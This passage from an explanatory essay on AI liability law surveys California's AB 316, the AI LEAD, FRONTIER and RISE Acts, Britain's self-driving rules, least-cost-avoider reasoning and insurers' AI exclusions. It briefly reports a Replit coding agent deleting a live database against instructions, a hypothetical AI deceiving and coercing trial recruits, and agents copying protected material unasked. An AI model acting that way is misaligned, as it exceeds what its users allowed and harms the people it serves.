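The Assembly approved the final version of the bill 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, pointed to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves and called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

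The closest historical parallel to AB 316 is the repeal of the fellow-servant rule, since a company can no longer disclaim responsibility for its software's mistakes as employers once did when one worker injured another. But repealing that rule made employers vicariously liable for their workers' negligence, while AB 316 does not make a company automatically liable for harm its AI causes. The victim still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other legal wrong.

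The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it can also blame other people. If the warehouse agent restarted a conveyor and injured a worker, its developer could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted on its own. But the developer could argue, perhaps on the same evidence, that no reasonable developer would have expected the restart. The US Supreme Court warned of a similar problem in *Schlemmer*, where it said that assumption of risk could return as contributory negligence.

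AB 316 can still help victims. If a developer argues that the harm was unforeseeable, the victim can respond with evidence that the developer knew its agents sometimes took unexpected actions. A pure autonomy defense could have made that evidence irrelevant. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban on that defense as "narrow but targeted."

### A federal right to sue

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. Developers would also be strictly liable for systems that were defective and unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused them in a foreseeable way.

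The bill covers financial and reputational harm as well as physical and psychological injury. The man with the unwanted sponsorship and the volunteer whom an agent attacked could both sue under it, although neither could use the EU directive. A victim who challenges a system's design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Courts would presume that dangers were not obvious to users under 18, so a company would find it harder to argue that a teenager needed no warning.

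Developers and deployers could not enforce terms that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit their liability. The ban would also cover terms that rule out a "forum or procedure," which appears to include compulsory arbitration and bans on class actions. This would remove the clauses that are hardest for users to escape under current law. Congress imposed a similar ban on interstate railroads in 1908.

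The bill would give deployers some protection. A hospital that licensed a diagnostic system would not be liable just for using it, but would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The hospital could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. This would give hospitals a reason to avoid developers that could not pay, and patients would be less likely to go uncompensated.

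Durbin argued that letting victims sue would make companies "develop their products with safety in mind" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). According to the sponsors' summary, companies often prefer to get products to market quickly (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

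Opponents have strong objections to the bill. It would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which the National Law Review notes could raise fairness and due process problems. A developer cannot go back and make a past product safer. The bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include some ordinary software that uses fixed formulas to make predictions or recommendations. Unlike the EU directive, the bill has no exemption for open-source software, so a volunteer who published a free model could face the same claims as OpenAI.

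The bill is also unclear about how much each defendant would owe. When a developer and a deployer are both at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable," but only for the portion of the harm it caused. That limit normally applies only to several liability. The bill does not mention the victim's own carelessness, so courts would have to decide whether it reduces damages.

The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup (2025). Like any pending bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it.

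### Would Congress override state law?

The AI LEAD Act would let states adopt stronger protections. Other proposals would preempt, or override, state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents argued in a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that an earlier version would have shielded AI companies from all accountability under state law, although that version's text appeared to preserve civil liability.

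The proposals from 2026 are narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not generally applicable ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan so far for the most advanced AI systems. He argued that the federal government has far more expertise and money for the job than any state. But he opposed the draft as written, because no court had interpreted "specifically regulating" and the phrase might invalidate many useful laws.

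In July the two representatives introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report safety incidents. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and rules protecting children. The House sent the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

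Negligence and product liability claims would therefore probably survive. AB 316 probably would too, since it concerns a defense in court, not disclosure, audits or incident reports. But the bill could indirectly weaken some injury claims, because victims could no longer cite violations of the overridden state safety laws as evidence of negligence. Violations of the bill's own requirements could replace that evidence if those requirements were at least as strict.

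The FRONTIER Act does protect from lawsuits the licensed evaluators that the largest developers would have to hire to check their precautions against catastrophic risks. If such a risk later caused harm, victims could sue an evaluator only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of willful misconduct. Even then, an evaluator that had followed the rules would be protected.

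Without this immunity, few companies might want to evaluate models, because a small evaluator could face a billion-dollar claim that no insurer would cover. But an evaluator that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to look hard for problems. The bill relies on the Commerce Department to address this by letting it revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator approved turn out to be inadequately protected. How well this substitutes for lawsuits depends on how closely the department monitors evaluators. Passing an evaluation would not give the developer immunity.

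Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The federal government could block a dangerous model only if it persuaded a court that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and catastrophic.

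Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that only Congress could strengthen the rules later. The draft would require a court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

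There is a serious case for requiring a court's approval, because a judge could prevent an official from using safety as an excuse to punish a company. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock describes the decision as sudden and says the company got no due process. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After criticism, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

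This dispute is mainly about who can stop a dangerous model, rather than who compensates the people it injures. But the power to stop a model matters most when its developer couldn't pay for all the harm the model might cause.

### Protecting developers when a professional is involved

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would make AI developers immune from civil liability for a system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client.

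To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a description of its training data, test results and limits. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. It would also have to tell professionals how the system is known to fail, and update all this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new problem. A developer that acted recklessly or willfully would get no immunity.

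The main argument for the bill is that professionals can catch errors in individual cases more easily than developers can. A doctor can examine the patient and order another test, while the developer may not know that the patient exists. Doctors also usually carry malpractice insurance. The bill's findings also state that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from using helpful tools. More patients could die as a result if the tools are good, as the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening suggests some are.

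Lummis says the bill does not offer "blanket immunity," because developers would have to disclose so much in return (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). Doctors need that information to decide when to trust a system, and companies now often keep it secret. Existing law also gives the bill some support, since a drug manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor.

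But the drug rule concerns warnings, and a patient can still sue over a drug that the company made badly. The RISE Act would shield developers even from claims over errors that a reasonable developer could have foreseen, which are claims of ordinary carelessness. A developer could publish its system's high error rate, decide not to spend money reducing it, and owe injured patients nothing unless a court found that decision reckless.

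In the earlier example of a missed tumor, damages were $1 million, and the hospital's doctor was 80 percent at fault and the developer 20 percent. Under the RISE Act, who would pay would depend on whether the state lets juries assign fault to someone who is immune, as some states do with an injured worker's employer.

| Rule | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability without immunity | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
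| RISE Act, if the jury can assign fault to the developer | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| RISE Act, if it cannot | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| EU directive, if the patient sues the developer and the system was defective | Any part the developer can recover from it | The rest | $1 million |

The patient would be worse off if the doctor had been careful but had only thirty seconds per scan, too little time to see the tumor. With the developer immune, the patient could recover only by proving that the hospital itself was careless. The patient might also challenge the immunity, because the bill applies only to professionals who exercise independent judgment when using their tools, and a doctor with thirty seconds may not have been able to do so.

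Of all these measures, the RISE Act comes closest to the fellow-servant rule, because another person's involvement would defeat a claim against the company that could have prevented the harm. But a patient can usually collect from the doctor or the hospital, whereas a railroad worker could rarely collect much from a switchman.

When Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits in 1986, it also created a fund to pay injured people without proof of fault. Unlike that law and the bargain the Supreme Court upheld in *White*, the RISE Act offers patients better information but no other source of compensation. AIP (2025), which tracks science legislation, lists no cosponsors and no action on the bill since its introduction.

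### Britain protects the person in the driver's seat

Britain has taken the opposite approach and protected the human overseer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how an authorized vehicle drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorization is responsible, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorization. The person remains responsible for things like insuring the car. The government does not expect to put the act fully into effect until the second half of 2027.

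The car may prompt the person to take over, but it must give them enough time to do it, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. The act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because she was testing a car that nobody had authorized to drive unsupervised. It would not protect a driver like George McGee either, since Tesla's Autopilot required him to keep watching the road.

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended the immunity, partly because people are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do. The act ends the immunity after the handover period, which addresses the risk that someone who faces no punishment may be slow to respond when the car needs help. It also requires authorized vehicles to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human.

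The immunity covers criminal penalties and does not determine who compensates victims. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay when an insured self-driving car causes an accident. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. This resembles workers' compensation, but victims receive full damages instead of fixed benefits. Their own carelessness can reduce the award. The insurer owes nothing to a person if the accident happened entirely because that person negligently let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

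After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it must still show that the manufacturer was legally responsible. If it cannot, motorists pay through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less financial reason to make the car safer.

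## Who can prevent AI harm most cheaply, and what liability rule follows?

A developer can usually prevent an AI harm most cheaply when one change to its system protects every user, so strict liability for developers suits such harms. When safety depends on what users and deployers do with the output, they can prevent harm more cheaply, and a rule that also weighs their care is a better fit. This reasoning comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply, a party economists now call the least-cost avoider.

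### Guards and roof props

When employers had to pay more for accidents, deaths from machinery probably fell, but deaths in coal mines rose. A factory owner could fit a guard on a machine once, but safety in a mine depended on each man setting the roof props in his own room.

Many AI safeguards resemble the guard. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on a feature that makes its agent ask before deleting anything, or each user could get the same protection by spending $50 a year on extra checks. With 10,000 users, the checks are cheaper, at $500,000 in total. With a million users, they cost $50 million, while the developer's feature costs $2 per user. The developer can provide the protection more cheaply when there are more than 40,000 users, and popular systems have far more than that.

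Other precautions resemble the roof props. A developer cannot see whether an accountant checks a chatbot's figures against the client's receipts. If the developer had to pay for every error, the accountant might stop checking.

Some AI developers can supervise their users in a way that mine owners could not supervise miners. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can have software check every conversation. This gives the developer more control over some hazards, making them less like those of mining and more like those of machinery, but it reduces users' privacy. The developer loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers.

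### Four harms compared

| Harm | Developer | Deployer | User | Least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a vulnerable user | Train safer replies, detect a crisis | Check ages, offer human help | Can do little in a crisis | Developer |
| A chatbot invents a legal citation | Link citations to real cases | Require a check before filing | Look up the case | The lawyer using it |
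| An agent deletes a client's data | Require approval, restrict access | Keep backups, separate live data | Read approval requests | Developer and deployer together |
| A criminal misuses a system | Refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts | Verify customers | Obey the law | The criminal, but the developer is often the only one whom liability can influence |

A person in a crisis is badly placed to judge a chatbot's replies, but the developer can improve them for everyone at once. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI graded the test itself,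 and the test did not measure harm to real users. Still, no user could have made that change, which is a good reason for the developer to pay when a defective reply causes an injury.

A lawyer, by contrast, can check a citation by looking it up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the brief after others questioned whether the cases existed. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes two minutes to look up a case, checking 20 citations costs $200, far less than a client might lose through a bad brief.

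Developers can make this check quicker but cannot replace it. In 2024 Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools that drew on real case databases, and the tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Newer tools are probably better, but even when they cite a real case, it may not support the lawyer's argument. The reasons for leaving the loss with the user are much weaker when someone without a lawyer relies on a chatbot, because that person may not know how to find a case or interpret it.

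Preventing an AI agent from deleting a customer's data usually requires precautions by both the customer and the company that provides the agent. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate test data from live data, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without acting. Lemkin had already given a clear instruction, so these changes were likely to do more to prevent another deletion than further warnings from him.

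Yao describes similar safeguards in other coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code may need a person's approval to edit files or run commands, and OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut approval requests by 84 percent in its own use. Fewer requests help because people who face constant ones are likely to stop reading them. Yao doubts that these safeguards also cover legally serious steps, such as spending a lot of money or publishing accusations.

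A consulting firm that uses an AI agent on a client's files can keep backups, which also protect the client against fires and careless employees. The client can do almost nothing to prevent the loss, so it should be able to recover the full amount from either company at fault and leave them to divide the cost.

Criminals could prevent deliberate misuse at no cost by obeying the law, but victims often cannot find them or collect from them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists precautions he thinks developers of the most advanced models must lead on, including monitoring for illegal requests and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter had cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests. The filter increased computing use by about 24 percent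 and led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

Those tests concerned dangerous weapons. Fraud is harder to detect because a fraudster's request to draft an email may look just like a salesperson's. Strict liability would make the developer pay for crimes it could not have distinguished from ordinary work, so a duty to take reasonable precautions suits fraud better.

### Replacing fault for autonomous vehicles

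Passengers in a fully autonomous vehicle have even less control over its safety than factory workers had over their machines. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that new technology changes accident law through four factors: how often it injures people, how severely, how hard liability is to prove, and how useful the technology is to society. He expects autonomous vehicles to cause far fewer accidents than human drivers, but worse injuries when they crash, because they may travel faster and closer together. Other scholars think the crashes could be less severe.

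If two cars and roadside equipment exchanged signals just before a crash, it could be difficult to prove what caused it. Data recorders would help, though experts would still have to interpret the data. Gifford therefore expects a system like workers' compensation, in which car manufacturers and the builders and operators of roadside equipment pay into a common fund. Victims would not have to prove fault or show which company had caused the crash.

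Gifford thinks these vehicles may be useful enough to justify limiting damages to subsidize their development, though he acknowledges that this would give manufacturers less reason to be careful. Injured people would pay for that subsidy, much as Horwitz and other critics said workers had paid to subsidize the railroads. If the whole public benefits from safer roads, taxpayers could fund the subsidy instead.

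In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a more detailed system called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. It would start once a quarter of the vehicles registered in the United States did not rely on a driver to take over. Manufacturers would pay into a fund covering medical bills, lost wages and set amounts for substantial pain and suffering. In return, people injured by these vehicles would generally lose the right to sue. The fund would not cover injuries that owners caused through their own negligence, such as failing to install updates.

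Abraham and Rabin prefer making manufacturers pay for injuries to having owners insure themselves, because a manufacturer can compare the cost of a safety feature with the injuries it would prevent. An owner's premium would affect the design only if buyers compared insurance quotes before choosing a car. Suppose two autonomous cars collide because one car's communication system failed. The other car's manufacturer would still pay for injuries to that car's passengers, which gives it a reason to look for ways to avoid such crashes. Negligence law would not give it that reason if no known precaution could have prevented the collision.

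They would leave out cars that may ask a driver to take over, since courts would have to work out whether the car or the driver had caused each accident. A proposal published by the Cato Institute in 2019 would instead make automakers responsible for accidents involving any car on public roads. That could repeat the problem of the coal mines, because human drivers would still control much of the danger.

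### Making developers pay for near misses

The damage from a car crash is limited, but a powerful AI system might help cause a disaster that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers, with punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that something much worse could have happened.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives and coerces people into taking part because it can't recruit enough of them honestly. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million altogether. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each another $20 million.

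The size of the punitive award depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to estimate. If the jury chose 0.02 percent, punitive damages would fall to $200 million. The developer would also consider the chance that no such lawsuit would ever be brought. If only one in ten equally risky deployments led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, and do so before an accident has provided any evidence.

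American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Legislatures could remove that requirement, as Weil suggests, but the Constitution would still limit the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. The Court might accept a formula based on catastrophic risk, but the proposal is weak without assurance that it would.

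### Adapting the rules courts already use

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI is enough like other products that courts can manage with smaller changes. He favors strict liability for developers of highly complex systems. Deployers would have a duty of care that grew with the information they received. A hospital that knew its system often missed one type of tumor would have to look for that type more carefully. Developers would therefore benefit from giving clear warnings, and hospitals would have reason to act on them. Herbosch does not expect deployers to check every output, because that would use up most of the time the system saves.

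He also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which sellers are already strictly liable. This would help victims who could not identify a better design, though the two sides would still argue about how much data was adequate.

Yao would assign fault according to how the person and the system were working together. When a professional follows an AI system's advice, courts would ask whether the developer had made the system's uncertainty clear and whether the professional had checked the advice. When a user sets a goal and an agent chooses the means, the developer could be liable for letting the agent take a drastic step without approval. If the agent abandoned the user's goal altogether, the developer would be strictly liable. Courts would use the system's log to decide which of these situations had occurred.

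This follows actual control more closely than a single rule for all AI, but the boundaries could be expensive to litigate. If someone asks an agent to free up disk space and it erases a client's files, it has pursued the right goal by a terrible method. But if it erases them while preparing a presentation, it may be unclear whether it abandoned its goal or was freeing space for the slides.

### What if developers' liability backfires?

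Developers who must pay for injuries may delay or withdraw useful products. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that general tort law can handle AI, and that new rules for particular technologies discourage experiments and protect large companies from competition. To encourage developers to meet a higher standard of care, Ball would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse if a government-authorized private body certified that they met it. Victims would then depend on these bodies to be strict with the companies they certify.

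Weil answers that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That holds if the developer receives the benefits, but patients and the public may receive most of them. Suppose a diagnostic system earns its maker $10 million a year before damages, causes $15 million in injuries, and prevents $50 million in others. A maker that had to pay the $15 million would withdraw the system, and patients would be worse off. Weil would subsidize such benefits directly, and Herbosch suggests society could bear part of the cost through subsidies or insurance. A fixed subsidy of $6 million a year would keep this system available, and its maker would still pay less in damages for each injury it prevented.

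Users may also take less care if someone else pays for the harm. Courts can limit this by reducing a careless user's award, and the developer could seek a share of the damages from a careless user who injured a stranger. The risk is more serious for lost data than for bodily injury, which people have their own reasons to avoid.

Neither answer helps when the damages from a disaster exceed the developer's assets. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a sixth of the punitive damages in Weil's example. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists this requirement among the main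 parts of his framework. Under this requirement, a developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors set aside enough money.

Damages for near misses would also fail if smaller accidents didn't precede disasters. Weil accepted, in a reply to readers of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that reveal a larger risk without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. Safety regulation, which van der Merwe and colleagues favor, has a clear advantage where a smaller accident is unlikely to give warning.

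Ball notes that developers that publish their models' weights often cannot monitor use, and that others can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. But these developers still choose the training data and decide whether to publish. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering dangerous biology material out of the training data made small open models resistant to extensive later training on it. The models could still use such material when someone supplied it in a prompt.

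A duty to take reasonable care before publication would fit this limited control. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a bioweapon. He does not think Meta could be liable if the release merely made competitors hurry and one of them caused harm, so he would consider regulating such releases directly.

Causation can be hard to prove for any AI system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material that the user never asked for. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts map how the choices of developers, deployers and users led to each step. Yao would let courts hold missing logs against the company that should have kept them.

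Even a complete log may not show whether a better system would have prevented the injury. Herbosch points out that medical malpractice cases raise the same problem, because a patient might have died despite good treatment. Courts in many American states let families recover for a lost chance of survival. If failure to detect a tumor reduced a patient's chance of survival from 60 to 40 percent, and the full loss was $1 million, the family could receive $200,000. Judges have mostly confined this rule to medical cases, so it is more likely to help a hospital patient than the family of someone who died after using a chatbot.

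### What would make premiums reward safety?

An insurer can learn little about a company's risk of rare accidents from its past claims. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of a serious AI accident each year and another has a 2 percent chance. After five years, the first has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the second has a 90 percent chance. An insurer that relied on their records would probably charge them the same, although the second is twice as likely to have a serious accident in any given year.

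Insurers would have to inspect AI systems instead, as they once inspected mines. They could measure how often a system fails at its intended task, check whether an agent needs approval for irreversible steps, and count how many planted errors its overseers catch. They would have to repeat these tests after major updates. A hospital's insurer could charge less if the hospital chose a better-tested system. That would put pressure on developers even when their contracts limited what they owed the hospital.

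Many AI accidents may also happen at once. If 10,000 businesses relied on the same model, a bad update could harm customers at every one of them. An insurer that charged each business $2,000 a year would collect $20 million, but claims of $1 million per business would cost it $10 billion. The insurer would have to limit how many of its insured businesses depended on one model, or pay other insurers to share the risk.

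### What insurers have done so far

American insurers have so far concentrated on excluding AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms that many insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims such as those for bodily injury. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, a definition that covers nearly any chatbot. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes a separate exclusion that the insurer Berkley labels "absolute."

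By August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), and no state-licensed insurer offered a standard product to replace the lost coverage. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that thousands of commercial general liability policies carried the standard form. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

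A few thousand policies is still few in a country with millions of businesses. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted an expert who expected rapid adoption but said it was too early to know how broad the exclusions would be. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not bought separate AI insurance. Kenneally's company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

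The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects companies and insurers to fight over this phrase. For example, if the cook who served a sauce containing nuts after an AI assistant called it safe had liability insurance with this exclusion, his insurer could blame the assistant and refuse to pay. The cook could reply that his own failure to read the label caused the harm. If the insurer won, the diner could collect only what the cook could afford. The exclusion might make a large restaurant chain choose its AI tools more carefully, but it would do little to change the behavior of a cook who has no savings to lose.

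Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI coverage to their main commercial policies. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers more commonly clarify their policies by excluding AI.

Dedicated AI insurance policies come closer to rewarding safety. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent, so the insurer must measure accuracy before selling the policy. Another new company, AIUC, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard. These policies are too new to show whether their buyers cause fewer accidents.
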